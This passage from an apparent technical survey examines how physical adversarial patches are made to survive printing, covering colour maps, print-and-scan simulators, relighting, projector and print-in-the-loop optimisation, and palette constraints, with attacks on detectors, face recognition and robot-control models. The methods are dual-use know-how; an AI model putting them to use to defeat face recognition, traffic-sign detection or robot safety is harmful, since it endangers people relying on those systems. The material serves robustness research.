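| YOLOv2 | Thys and colleagues' code | 24% | 18% | 75% |
| YOLOv2 | Colour map, no cloth warping | 48% | 37% | 77% |
| YOLOv2 | Colour map and cloth warping | 74% | 57% | 77% |
| Faster R-CNN | Thys and colleagues' code | 22% | 14% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN | Colour map, no cloth warping | 34% | 26% | 76% |
| Faster R-CNN | Colour map and cloth warping | 61% | 47% | 77% |

If the colour map protected patterns much better than the penalty does, patterns made with the map should have kept a clearly larger share of their effect after printing. The difference is negligible against YOLOv2. It is larger against Faster R-CNN, but is calculated from two low success rates. The patterns also differ in more than their treatment of colour, and the printed tests included people and places that the digital tests did not. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against the map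 being more protective. It does show that most of the paper's large advantage over the older patch was present before printing.

Lowering the weight on smoothness raised the pattern's success against YOLOv2 from 74% to 82% in the digital test but reduced it from 57% to 51% in print. The paper's explanation is that a camera may not capture the sharper pattern well. A colour map that converts each pixel separately cannot predict this loss of detail, however accurate its colours are.

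### PadvFace on the palette and on the sticker

Among these studies, only PadvFace directly tests what a colour map adds. Its network trained for 100,000 passes over the 512 chart colours, which had been printed and photographed from 50 cm under normal indoor light. Its mean squared error on those colours was 0.0001, with colour channels scaled from 0 to 1. On printed stickers, the mean squared error was 0.006 with the map and 0.014 without it.

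The square roots of these figures give a typical error, on the 0–255 scale, of about 2.6 units on the palette and 20 on the stickers, compared with 30 for an uncorrected sticker. The map therefore removed about a third of the typical error on a real pattern, far less than the palette result would suggest.

Part of the gap arises because 0.0001 is a training error, measured on the colours used to fit the map. With so many parameters, the network may have fitted some of the noise in the chart. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the chart has eight values per channel, so neighbouring colours are only about 36 units apart. The map would have to behave very erratically between them to be wrong by 20 units.

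A more likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. The palette figure compares colours averaged over large squares, and averaging hides blur and sensor noise. The sticker figure compares whole images, so blurred edges and slight misalignment also count as errors. The structural similarity score, which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images, rose only from 0.55 to 0.62 with the map. Small, even shifts in colour have little effect on this score, so 0.62 suggests that much of the remaining error was in the detail. A change in lighting between the chart and the sticker could also have contributed.

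(The paper also reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rose from 18.27 to 21.58 dB. It labels lower values as better, but a higher ratio means a smaller error, so this result agrees with the others.)

The ablation used three people, each trying not to be recognised by the face-recognition model ArcFace. Each score measures the similarity between a new photograph and a reference photograph of the same person, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

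| Sticker | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Made without the map | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Made with the map | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The map helped in all three cases. But the stickers made without it already lowered the similarity by 0.62 on average, and the map added only 0.05 to that drop. The test had no unoptimised sticker as a control, so some of the 0.62 may come from covering part of the forehead.

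Three people is also a very small sample. If the map made no difference and each person's result were equally likely to go either way, all three results would still favour the map one time in eight. The paper reports no repeated optimisations, so it doesn't show how much two stickers made in the same way differ.

The set-up probably favoured the map, too, because this ablation used a version of PadvFace without random lighting changes during optimisation. The sticker made without the map had little protection against a colour shift. A sticker optimised with random brightness and contrast might have tolerated some of the shift, so adding the map would have improved it less.

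### Colour maps for robot-control models

Two studies from 2026 use colour maps for patches against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *TRAP* prints a colour board, photographs it in the real scene and trains a network on the pairs of file colours and photographed colours. During optimisation, the network converts the patch's colours, and a homography then places the patch in the camera's view. EOT covers the remaining variation.

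All the physical tests in *TRAP* used calibrated patches, so neither the results nor the example images show how much the colour map strengthened the attack. A 20 cm square patch altered at least one of the model's reasoning steps in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot completed the wrong task in 5 of the 15. With larger prints used as a tablecloth and partly covered by objects, the robot completed the wrong task in 19 of 50 trials for one optimisation method and 17 of 50 for another.

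Ye and colleagues follow the same approach with their third-order polynomial, keeping it fixed during the optimisation. They add random brightness changes and noise. Their printed patch redirected the robot in 8 of 15 trials, against 4 of 15 for a baseline, but this comparison tests how they chose the robot states to optimise for. They do not test the effect of the colour map either.

The only direct evidence in these studies that colour mapping helps comes from PadvFace's three stickers. There are good reasons to expect a benefit, especially when the colour shift is large, but none of the studies measured how much colour mapping helps on current models.

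### Checking a map before relying on it

A low error on the chart shows only that the map reproduces its own training data. A proper test needs perhaps 60 extra printed colours that were not used in the fit. Random colours are better than cells removed from the chart's grid, because removing a cell leaves an unusually wide gap and makes a lookup table seem less accurate than it is. It also helps to include the colours that appear most often in the finished pattern.

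The average error can hide a serious fault in one part of the gamut, so the tester should also look at the largest errors. If these are all in saturated blues, for instance, the chart needs more cells there or the map needs a more flexible form. The tester can also compare the map's error with two baselines. Using the requested colours as the prediction gives the error without a map, and the difference between two photographs of the same chart shows how small an error one can reasonably hope for.

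The next step is to print the actual pattern, photograph it and align the photo with the prediction. The numbers below are invented, but the second and last are close to those in PadvFace.

| Comparison | Typical error, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same chart | 2 |
| Map against the chart colours used to fit it | 3 |
| Map against held-out colours | 4 |
| Map against flat areas of the printed pattern | 9 |
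| Map against every pixel of the printed pattern | 20 |

Here the map predicts new colours well, since the error rises only from 3 to 4. The rise to 9 on flat areas of the pattern suggests something changed between the two prints or photographs, such as the lighting, the white balance or the drying time. Photographing the chart and the pattern side by side would show whether the camera and lighting are responsible. The further rise to 20 comes mostly from edges and fine detail, where a better colour map would not help. The tester can blur the prediction by the measured amount and see how far the error falls. If the chart colours have shifted under new lighting, the tester needs a new map or a method that allows for the change.

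Finally, the tester should run the vision model on both the predicted pattern and the photographed one, because an error of 9 units may not affect one pattern but make another fail. If the predicted pattern succeeds in 70% of views and the photographed one in 68%, the map is good enough for that test. If the photographed pattern succeeds in only 30%, the tester can use the errors on flat areas and at edges to decide what to investigate first.

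## When a fixed colour map is not enough: image models, random variation and real photographs

A colour map predicts each recorded pixel from that pixel's requested colour alone, and it holds only for the light and camera used to photograph the chart. Suppose a map predicts 0.12 for black and 0.80 for white, and the pattern has white lines one pixel wide on a black ground. If the lens averages each pixel with the neighbour on either side, the camera records the lines at about 0.35, not the predicted 0.80. If someone switches on a second lamp, the predictions for all colours become wrong.

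A tester can account for blur and fine detail by training a network on whole images instead of single colours, and can account for changing light by varying the colours at random during the optimisation. Photographing the real pattern while optimising it addresses both problems, but takes far more work.

### Networks trained on photographs of prints

In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues trained networks to turn an image file into a likely photograph of its print. For training data, they printed 200 ordinary photographs on a Canon inkjet printer and photographed the prints with an iPhone 6s.

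They tried two kinds of network, pix2pix and CycleGAN. Both have a generator, which produces the imitation photograph, and a discriminator, which learns to tell imitations from real photographs and so pushes the generator to improve. Pix2pix also penalises differences from the matching photograph pixel by pixel, so its training pairs need careful alignment. CycleGAN does not need matched pairs. It trains a second generator to turn photographs back into files, and requires a round trip through both generators to restore the original image.

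The test used 102 other images and the classifier Inception-v3. For each image, the attack targeted the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability, and it could change any colour value by at most 30 units. All the methods succeeded on every file before printing. The last column below gives the share of photographed prints for which the classifier ranked the target label first.

| Image that receives the noise | Optimisation method | Success in print |
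|---|---|---|
| Original file | Basic iterative method | 0.00 |
| Original file | Eykholt and colleagues' method, using photographs of the unaltered print | 0.55 |
| Original file | EOT | 0.78 |
| CycleGAN output | EOT | 0.85 |
| Pix2pix output | EOT | 0.91 |
| Real photograph of the print | EOT | 0.84 |

It would be natural to credit the rise from 0.78 to 0.91 to an accurate simulation of printing. However, the optimisation does not simulate the printing of the noise at all. Leaving out a term that limits the size of the noise, it solves

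$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L\big(F(t(p(X)+\delta)),\,y'\big)\big]$$

where $X$ is the original file, $p$ is the trained network, $\delta$ is the noise and $t$ is a random transformation. $F$ is the classifier, and the loss $L$ falls as the target label $y'$ becomes more likely. The network acts only on the original image, so the gradient carries no information about what printing will do to the noise. A simulation of the printed attack would need $p(X+\delta)$ in place of $p(X)+\delta$.

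The network only supplies the image that receives the noise. Jan and colleagues reasoned that an image that had already lost detail to printing would lose less the second time. To test this, they put 30 images through four successive rounds of printing and photographing. The mean squared difference from the original was 1,789 after the first round, then 3,181, 4,625 and 4,853. By this measure, the second and third rounds each added nearly as much to the difference as the first, and only the fourth added much less.

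A real photograph of the print is a perfect simulation, but using it as the base image scored only 0.84. That is lower than pix2pix by about seven images out of 102, a difference that could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a more accurate simulation helped. CycleGAN's outputs were also closer to the real photographs than pix2pix's on a measure of perceived difference, but its attack was weaker.

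The pix2pix outputs may not have been very accurate. Their structural similarity to the real photographs was about 0.45, while the original files in the repeated-printing test scored 0.69 against photographs of their prints. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and may have aligned them differently. Jan and colleagues suggest that the network's output is easier to attack because it has lost some of the features that identify the original object. That explanation fits the results better than the idea that the network simulates real photographs accurately.

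They also tried the finished images on other equipment. With a Xerox laser printer, the pix2pix method's success rose from 0.91 to 0.97, which they attribute to the printer's higher resolution. But success also rose for plain EOT, which uses no network, from 0.78 to 0.91. The Xerox evidently preserved the noise better, and the pix2pix method's lead shrank from 13 points to 6. With a Motorola phone in place of the iPhone, the lead grew to 22 points, 0.90 against 0.68.

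Plain EOT was also a weak baseline for colour, because it varied only the image's size, angle and position. Adding random brightness and contrast might have narrowed the gap. The advantage may not carry over to adversarial patches, because optimisation of a patch usually starts from grey or random pixels, which contain no original object for the network to weaken.

### Putting the simulator inside the optimisation

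In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) added pix2pix and CycleGAN networks that simulate printing and scanning to the random transformations in EOT. They passed the altered image through these networks, so the gradient accounts for the predicted effect of printing on the noise.

Their main target was a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. They attacked it with an iterative gradient method and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances success against the size of the change. This classifier is unusually hard to fool because the attack has to remove the printer's traces from an image, and printing the result on the same machine puts them back. They also attacked a licence-plate detector by changing only the plate in a picture of a car, then printing the picture and photographing it with a phone.

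| Test | EOT without simulators | EOT with simulators | Maximum change, on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer classifier, iterative attack | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.15, raised to 0.4 |
| Printer classifier, Carlini–Wagner | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.15, raised to 0.4 |
| Licence plates, iterative attack | 11 of 19 | 14 of 19 | 0.063, raised to 0.188 |

The gains are hard to interpret because Purnekar and colleagues allowed much larger changes when they used the simulators (last column), and larger changes survive printing better with or without a simulator. For the iterative attack on the printer classifier, their reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical change of about 25 units on the 0–255 scale without the simulators and 56 with them. Running ordinary EOT with the larger limit would have shown how much of the gain came from the simulators.

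On the licence plates, the typical change grew only from about 17 units to 20, so the comparison is fairer. But the gain was just three plates. The simulator was also a poor match for that test because it was trained on flatbed scans of prints.

Like a colour map, a network of this kind needs suitable training data. Purnekar and colleagues cut 100 printed and scanned pictures of faces into more than 4,600 small squares. Faces contain few saturated greens and blues, so the network has few examples from which to predict the colours that an adversarial patch often uses. For a patch test, the training set should include colour charts and some earlier patches. Otherwise the optimisation may settle on colours that the network predicts wrongly.

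CycleGAN can also get colours wrong, because a wrong colour can still meet its round-trip requirement if the second generator can reverse the error. Purnekar and colleagues saw slight colour shifts and speckles after about 200 passes through the training data, and had to change the training procedure and stop it early. Before relying on a simulator, a tester can feed it a digital colour chart and compare the output with a photograph of the printed chart. If a polynomial predicts the flat colours more accurately, it makes sense to use the polynomial for colour and a separate blur for detail.

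### Random variation and the cost of a wide range

A fixed colour map would not have suited Athalye and colleagues, because their 3D printer produced different colours each time. Besides applying random errors to each colour channel, they multiplied the brightness of the whole image by a factor between 0.5 and 2, shifted it by up to 0.15 and added noise. Together, these changes could turn a mid-grey pixel into anything from black to white.

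The turtle was more successful than their other object, a baseball optimised for the label "espresso". The classifier labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and gave a different wrong label in another 31. They made no version of either object without the random colour terms, so how much those terms contributed is unknown.

EOT gives weight to every condition in its range, including ones that will never occur in the test. Suppose a range contains ten equally likely lighting conditions. One pattern succeeds in 90% of photographs under the first condition and 20% under each of the others, for an average of 27%. A second pattern succeeds in 70% under all ten, so EOT selects it. If the test uses only the first condition, the selected pattern's success rate is 20 points lower than the other's. If the light then changes to another of the ten conditions, the first pattern's rate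 falls from 90% to 20%, while the second's stays at 70%.

An accurate colour map with a narrow range of random variation suits a laboratory test with fixed lamps and locked camera settings, while an outdoor test needs a wider range. To measure how wide, the tester can photograph the same printed chart at several times of day, or under each lamp the test will use, and fit a colour map to each photograph. Each optimisation step then uses one of these maps, chosen at random. This covers the measured variation without adding all the colour errors that a generous estimate of the range would allow.

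The simulation should also reflect which errors are shared across pixels. A passing cloud dims the whole patch, so every pixel in a simulated photograph should get the same brightness factor. Sensor noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it should be drawn separately for each one. If the brightness factor were also drawn separately, the errors would largely cancel out over any coloured area, and the optimisation would do little to make the pattern robust to changes in lighting.

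### Relighting fitted to each scene

When a photograph of the scene already exists, the tester can estimate the lighting from it. *REAP* contains 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs and adjusts each digital patch to the light on its sign. Besides trying polynomials, the benchmark tests a simpler formula and adopts it:

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 80th percentile is 0.50 and the 20th is 0.10, a white patch pixel becomes 0.50 and a black one becomes 0.10, so the patch has no more contrast than the dimly lit sign.

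*REAP* tests the formula on photographs of 11 signs in four places, taken with and without a real patch. The typical error in the predicted patch was 0.110, or about 28 units on the 0–255 scale. The best polynomial did no better, at 0.113. Part of the error probably comes from the printer, because the sign's colours show how the light has changed but not how the patch's colours printed. The formula also uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for red, green and blue, so it cannot reproduce the colour cast of a warm street lamp. A tester can reduce the printer error by applying a measured printer map before relighting the patch.

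Even this crude relighting lowered the benchmark's attack success rate by 23 percentage points against the detector YOLOF and by 14 points against Faster R-CNN. A patch pasted into a dim scene at full contrast is stronger than any printed patch could be there, so a digital test without relighting makes the detector seem less robust than it is.

Adding random colour changes during the optimisation made almost no difference. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs with the ordinary patches and 15.5% to 16.1% with patches optimised this way. Random variation could still help with prints, because the benchmark never printed these patches, and its simulated colours changed only by the relighting formula, which the optimisation already included.

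### Why coloured light is hard to simulate

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested how well digital colour changes reproduce real ones. They placed a printed patch in a fixed indoor scene with objects such as a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. The patch was meant to stop the YOLOv3 detector from finding these objects. They then changed the colour of a lamp and tried to reproduce each change digitally.

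At first they set the digital hue to the value shown in the lamp's app. The results did not match, so they trained a small network to choose the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that would make the ordinary scene look most like the photograph under coloured light. In their highlighted comparison, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the digital version. Lower precision means a stronger patch, so the simulation overstated the attack's strength. The paper's figure of up to a 64% discrepancy comes from this comparison.

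The figure comes from one scene under one colour of light, so it is not a typical error. The network also had only 28 images, 23 of them for training and one for the final test. The digital patch was generally stronger than the printed one even under ordinary light, so the gap may include losses from printing as well as the failure to match the lamp.

There is still a good physical reason to expect a digital hue change to match coloured light poorly. The digital change rotates every colour by the same angle. Rotating pure red, (1, 0, 0), by 240 degrees gives pure blue, (0, 0, 1), but leaves white paper white. No single hue angle can reproduce the effects of a blue lamp, which makes white paper look blue and red ink look nearly black, because red ink reflects very little blue light.

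Multiplying each channel by its own factor is more realistic. A bluish lamp with factors of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 turns white into (0.2, 0.3, 1.0) and red into (0.2, 0, 0). Athalye and colleagues use such factors, but their range of 0.7 to 1.3 covers only mild colour casts. A wider range would still be approximate, because two inks that match under one lamp can differ under another. For a test under strongly coloured light, it is safer to photograph the chart under that lamp.

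The printed patch stopped working when the lamp's hue was between about 200 and 300 degrees (blue to purple). The digital test showed only a slight disturbance, between 150 and 200 degrees, so a tester relying on the simulation would have missed the failure and looked under the wrong colours.

Schack and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they fixed the camera's exposure and raised the room's brightness. The printed patch lost its effect once the image became overexposed, while the digital patch worked equally well at every brightness. A simulation should therefore clip values at the camera's maximum. If that maximum is 1.0 and the light becomes 1.8 times as strong, values of 0.6 and 0.9 should both become 1.0, which removes the contrast between them.

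### Optimising with a projector

Biton and colleagues avoid simulation by using a projector. They repeatedly project a pattern onto the object, photograph the scene, run the detector on the photograph and use the result to update the pattern. Each photograph includes the real blur, light and camera processing, so they don't need a colour map.

The table gives YOLOv3's confidence in each object. Biton and colleagues used a camera with two lenses and reported results using one lens's scores and using the higher of the two lenses' scores.

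| Object | Printed sticker, one lens | Projection, one lens | Projection, higher of two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The projected patterns were much stronger than the stickers, but some depended heavily on the viewpoint. For the car, confidence rose from 0.16 to 0.59 when a second lens on the same camera was included. Outdoors, projection reduced the detector YOLOv4's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0, and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. Confidence fluctuated during optimisation because the scene changed between photographs.

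These results do not isolate the benefit of optimising on real photographs. The stickers came from a digital optimisation with no colour map, so the comparison changes both the method and the medium. The projector also altered the scene much more than the stickers did. The average difference from a photograph without any pattern was about 26,300 with projection and 6,600 with a sticker, partly because stray light reached areas outside the patch. Projecting the digitally optimised pattern would have separated the effect of the medium from that of the method, and projecting an unoptimised pattern of the same brightness would have shown how much the light alone impaired the detectors.

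A successful projector attack also doesn't show that the pattern can be printed. Ink changes how much of the room's light a surface reflects, while a projector adds light without changing the surface's reflectance. Suppose a white cup reflects 80% of the light, the room supplies 1 unit of light and the projector can add up to 2. With the projector, the cup's brightness can range from 0.8 to 2.4. Black ink that reflects 5% would lower it to 0.05, but ink could not raise it above 1, the amount of light the room supplies.

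A projector can therefore make saturated, bright blues that are far outside a printer's gamut, but it cannot make the dark areas that ink produces easily. The effect of projection also depends on the colour of the surface. In tests on six cups that differed only in colour, it reduced the detector's confidence by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 46% on the orange cup and 45% on the blue one. Biton and colleagues did not print any of the patterns they optimised by projection. A tester using a projector to develop a printed patch would at least have to restrict the projected colours to those that the printer can match under the same room light.

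### Straight-through gradients from real prints

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) ran a similar cycle with physical prints in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. After each change to the image, they printed it on a colour laser printer, photographed the sheet with an iPhone 13 Pro and ran a classifier on the photograph.

A photograph gives the exact effect of the current image, but no gradient for improving it. Xu and colleagues use the same device as the snapping method for palettes, a straight-through gradient. If $d$ is the whole change from file to cropped photograph, the classifier $f$ receives

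$$f\big((x+\delta)+\mathrm{sg}[d(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)]\big)$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the change to it. As before, sg marks a constant for the gradient calculation. The classifier therefore receives the real photograph, while the update treats any change in a file pixel as if it produced the same change in the photograph.

Suppose a file pixel has the value 0.50 and the classifier receives a photograph in which that pixel is 0.44. If the classifier's gradient shows that a brighter pixel would help the attack, the method raises the file value to 0.504, prints the sheet again and measures what the camera now records.

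They tested six images against the classifier ResNet-50, which identified five of them correctly both as unaltered files and as prints. The table shows how many it still classified correctly after a 12-step attack.

| Maximum change, 0–255 scale | Ordinary attack, file | Ordinary attack, print | Straight-through attack, file | Straight-through attack, print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
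| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With changes limited to 4 units, too small for most people to notice, none of the prints from the straight-through attack were classified correctly. This comparison is cleaner than the projector test because both attacks used the same printer, camera and limit. However, it covers only six images, with one photograph of each finished print. That is enough to show that the method can work, but not to give a reliable success rate or predict how the prints would do under another lamp.

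Patterns optimised on photographs need to be judged on photographs. With a limit of 2 units, the classifier was right about five of the six altered files, the same as with no attack, but about only two of the prints. A tester who checked these patterns digitally before printing would have discarded them.

Xu and colleagues argue that the direction of their gradient is always right, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. This is reasonable for small changes to an ordinary picture but often fails for a saturated patch. Outside the printer's gamut, raising the blue value in the file may not change the print, and changing the green value can also change the blue that the camera records. The argument also requires each pixel in the file to line up with the same pixel in the photograph. Xu and colleagues say their printed attacks remained much weaker than digital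 ones partly because of imperfect cropping and the narrower range of pixel values in the photographs.

They tested patches only in CARLA, a driving simulator. A patch optimised without straight-through gradients reduced a detector's average precision from 43.29% to 38.73%, while one optimised with them reduced it to 0%. The simulator reproduced realistic lighting and shadows but not ink or paper, so the result supports the method for complex lighting but does not show whether it helps with printed patches.

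### Making a few prints go further

Each 12-step attack needed 13 prints, including one of the random starting pattern. That is manageable for small changes to a picture, but an adversarial patch may need hundreds or thousands of steps, and EOT also requires many views at each step.

A cheaper approach, which none of these studies tested, is to combine occasional prints with a colour map. The tester optimises the patch with the map, prints it and photographs it, then uses the difference between the photograph and the prediction as a correction:

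$$\hat y(\delta)=m(\delta)+\big[y_0-m(\delta_0)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the colour map, $\delta$ is the current pattern, $\delta_0$ is the last printed version, and $y_0$ is its photograph, straightened to line up with the pattern. If the map predicted 0.46 for one area and the camera recorded 0.40, the optimisation subtracts 0.06 from the map's predictions there until the next print. The gradient comes from the map, so unlike the straight-through gradient, it reflects the gamut and the links between channels.

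The correction becomes less reliable as the pattern changes from the last print, especially near edges, where the error depends on the neighbouring colours. The tester can limit how much the colours change before printing again, and average several photographs to keep the noise of a single shot out of the correction. If the difference between the next print and the corrected prediction is no larger than the difference between two photographs of the same sheet, further printing will not make the prediction more accurate for that set-up.

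## What each fabrication constraint costs in attack strength

Correcting a simulation with photographs makes it more accurate but doesn't remove the printer's limits. Restricting a pattern to printable colours or coarse detail should help it survive printing, but it rules out some patterns, possibly including the strongest. Whether the constraint is worthwhile depends on how much success the pattern loses in digital images because of it, and how much better the constrained pattern does in print than an unconstrained one.

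To measure how a constraint changes attack success in simulation and in print, a tester runs two optimisations that differ only in that constraint, then scores each pattern both ways. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, the heavier smoothness penalty lowered attack success against YOLOv2 by 8 percentage points in simulation but raised it by 6 in print. A purely digital comparison would have favoured the pattern that did worse on a real shirt. Few other papers report either change from matched runs. Most add a constraint and print the result without optimising a comparable pattern that lacks it.

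A constraint can also make the attack stronger in simulation. It cannot improve on the best possible pattern for the training images, since an unconstrained search could choose that pattern too. But real searches stop short of the best pattern, and a constraint may make the search easier. It may also keep the pattern from relying on peculiarities of the training images that do not carry over to other images or models.

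### Two decals with different palettes

Shrestha and colleagues provide the best-controlled simulated estimate of how much a palette weakens an attack. They optimised decals for vehicle roofs in computer-rendered aerial images, using either a palette of evenly spaced RGB colours or one taken from their printed chart. They ran each palette three times with different random seeds. All seventeen recorded settings were the same across runs, including a decal width of 2 metres, 3,000 optimisation steps and 855 training examples.

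They optimised every decal against SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model that labels each pixel, and RetinaNet, an object detector. They tested the decals on these and nine other models, using 2,534 images of three vehicles that were not in the training set. An attack succeeds if the model locates the vehicle without the decal but not with it. CLIPSeg appears twice below because a text prompt sets its target. The last column is the difference divided by the standard deviation between seeds.

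| Model | Measured palette, mean (range) | Evenly spaced palette, mean (range) | Difference | Relative to seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.775 (0.768–0.785) | 0.655 (0.647–0.667) | +0.120 | 12.6 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.147 (0.127–0.172) | 0.106 (0.098–0.118) | +0.041 | 2.3 |
| FCN-R50 | 0.213 (0.193–0.228) | 0.187 (0.180–0.195) | +0.025 | 1.9 |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.060 (0.058–0.064) | 0.050 (0.045–0.060) | +0.010 | 1.6 |
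| SegFormer-B2 | 0.017 (0.014–0.018) | 0.012 (0.009–0.013) | +0.005 | 2.5 |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.035 (0.030–0.039) | 0.037 (0.034–0.042) | −0.003 | 0.7 |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.434 (0.424–0.444) | 0.553 (0.545–0.562) | −0.120 | 13.1 |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.414 (0.396–0.424) | 0.536 (0.519–0.545) | −0.122 | 8.2 |
| RetinaNet | 0.051 (0.051–0.052) | 0.054 (0.052–0.056) | −0.002 | 1.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.027 (0.026–0.029) | 0.034 (0.029–0.040) | −0.007 | 1.7 |
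| FCOS | 0.056 (0.053–0.061) | 0.066 (0.065–0.068) | −0.010 | 3.1 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.044 (0.041–0.049) | 0.062 (0.062–0.063) | −0.018 | 6.4 |

The measured palette did better in all three runs on DeepLabv3 and both SegFormer models. The evenly spaced palette did better in all three runs on CLIPSeg, FCOS and YOLOv8n. On Faster R-CNN, the two palettes' ranges are only 0.0004 apart, which is too little to count, and on the other four models the ranges overlap.

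Complete separation between two groups of three runs is only modest evidence. Six scores can be divided between two conditions, three each, in 20 ways, and in two of those every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. If the palette made no difference, a model would still show complete separation one time in ten, so we would expect about one such result among the twelve. Seven clear separations are far more than that, but the twelve results are not independent, because every model was tested on the same six decals.

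The differences on DeepLabv3, CLIPSeg and YOLOv8n are 6 to 13 times the seed variation, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the optimisation. The gain on SegFormer-B0 is less certain, at 2.3 times the seed variation. A fourth run for each palette would have helped, because two sets of four runs separate completely by chance only one time in 35.

Over three runs of each palette, the measured palette had a clear advantage on three of the six segmentation models with fixed classes and did slightly worse on UPerNet-Swin-T. In the first run alone, it did better on all six.

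Some of the larger differences need qualifying. The unoptimised reference design already made CLIPSeg miss 33% of vehicles with the prompt "a car" and 37% with "a parked car". With those misses subtracted, the measured palette reduced the effect of optimisation by about half for "a car" and nearly three-quarters for "a parked car". DeepLabv3 located the vehicle in only 678 of the 2,534 clean images, so its gain applies to about a quarter of them. The differences on the detectors are between attacks that barely work, since optimisation added at most 0.026 to the success rate with either palette.

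Repeating the optimisation also doesn't show how much the results would vary with other vehicles. Nearly half the test images show the same box truck. On that truck, the measured-palette decal helped SegFormer-B0 find more of the vehicle, raising its prediction's overlap with the correct outline by 0.128 on average. Shrestha and colleagues explain that with three vehicles, their 95% intervals can exclude zero only if an effect holds on every vehicle.

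They printed only a decal with the measured palette, so the gain in print is unknown. The simulation may also have favoured the evenly spaced palette, because its decal contained colours the printer could not make, and that decal's advantage against CLIPSeg could disappear on paper. Recolouring it with the chart measurements and scoring it again would have tested this without another print.

### Chroma, number of colours and hue

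Shrestha and colleagues call the measured palette the printer's gamut, but the optimisation used only eight colours from the chart, plus the flat colours of the reference design. An ordinary printer can make thousands of colours, so the comparison measures only the effect of this short list and can't show how much limiting the attack to the printer's full gamut would weaken it.

They first suspected that the measured palette helped because its colours were duller, which might have kept the optimisation from relying on detail that the camera loses. To test this, they optimised eleven more decals against the same two models and scored them on SegFormer-B0. One repeated the measured palette, and each of the others changed it in one respect:

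| Palette | Colours | Mean chroma | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, repeated | 8 | 32.8 | 0.151 |
| Half the chroma | 8 | 16.4 | 0.103 |
| Chroma raised by half | 8 | 47.7 | 0.146 |
| Chroma doubled | 8 | 58.6 | 0.142 |
| Fewer chart colours | 3 | 31.9 | 0.110 |
| Fewer chart colours | 5 | 31.7 | 0.119 |
| More chart colours | 16 | 34.0 | 0.107 |
| More chart colours | 32 | 33.7 | 0.126 |
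| Random hues A | 8 | 30.2 | 0.035 |
| Random hues B | 8 | 32.8 | 0.113 |
| Random hues C | 8 | 27.5 | 0.136 |

Results for this model vary by about 0.018 between seeds. Raising the chroma to 54.6, the average for the evenly spaced palette, made no detectable difference, so dullness does not explain the measured palette's advantage. Halving the chroma reduced success. The number of colours also shows no trend, but this test is less decisive because the reference design's own colours probably remained available in every run. If so, the three-colour decal could use more than three colours.

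The three random palettes keep the lightness and intended chroma of the eight measured colours but change their hues. Their results range from 0.035 to 0.136, with a standard deviation three times the seed variation. Converting the colours to sRGB lowered the chroma of two of the palettes, but this can't explain the spread, because the dullest of the three did best. The spread depends heavily on palette A. Without it, the results differ by only 0.023, which two runs with the same palette could easily produce.

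Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the particular colours matter more than their number or average chroma, and they leave the reason open. Their results also suggest that much of the apparent advantage of printable colours on SegFormer-B0 may come from one lucky choice of eight. On that model, the eight measured colours averaged 0.147 and the evenly spaced palette averaged 0.106. The palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours, all from the same printed chart, had an average success of 0.116. The 32-colour palette, which represents the gamut most fully, was only 0.020 above the evenly spaced one, though single runs can't settle the question.

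A poor result with one palette is weak evidence that a model is robust. A tester using only palette A would have found less than a quarter of the success rate obtained with the eight measured colours. Drawing several palettes from the chart and optimising a pattern with each reduces the risk of mistaking a poor palette for a robust model. The tester should choose among the palettes using separate validation images, because choosing on the final test images would overstate the best palette's success rate.

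### The combined cost of four constraints

Shrestha and colleagues also compared decals with and without their full set of constraints, which they add in this order:

1. A band limit blurs away detail that the camera cannot resolve from the air.
2. A smoothness penalty discourages colour changes, except at the edges of the reference design.
3. A palette restricts the colours.
4. A reference design limits how far the decal's appearance may depart from an ordinary vehicle marking.

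The band limit follows from the number of decal pixels that fit across one image pixel:

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

Here $R$ is the decal's width in pixels, $s$ is its width in metres and $g$ is the width of ground covered by one image pixel. A decal 256 pixels and 2 metres wide, photographed at 0.056 metres per image pixel, gives $\rho=7.17$. Each image pixel averages about 51 decal pixels, so finer detail never reaches the model. Removing that detail should weaken the attack only slightly at this altitude, but may weaken it more at lower altitudes, where the camera resolves finer detail.

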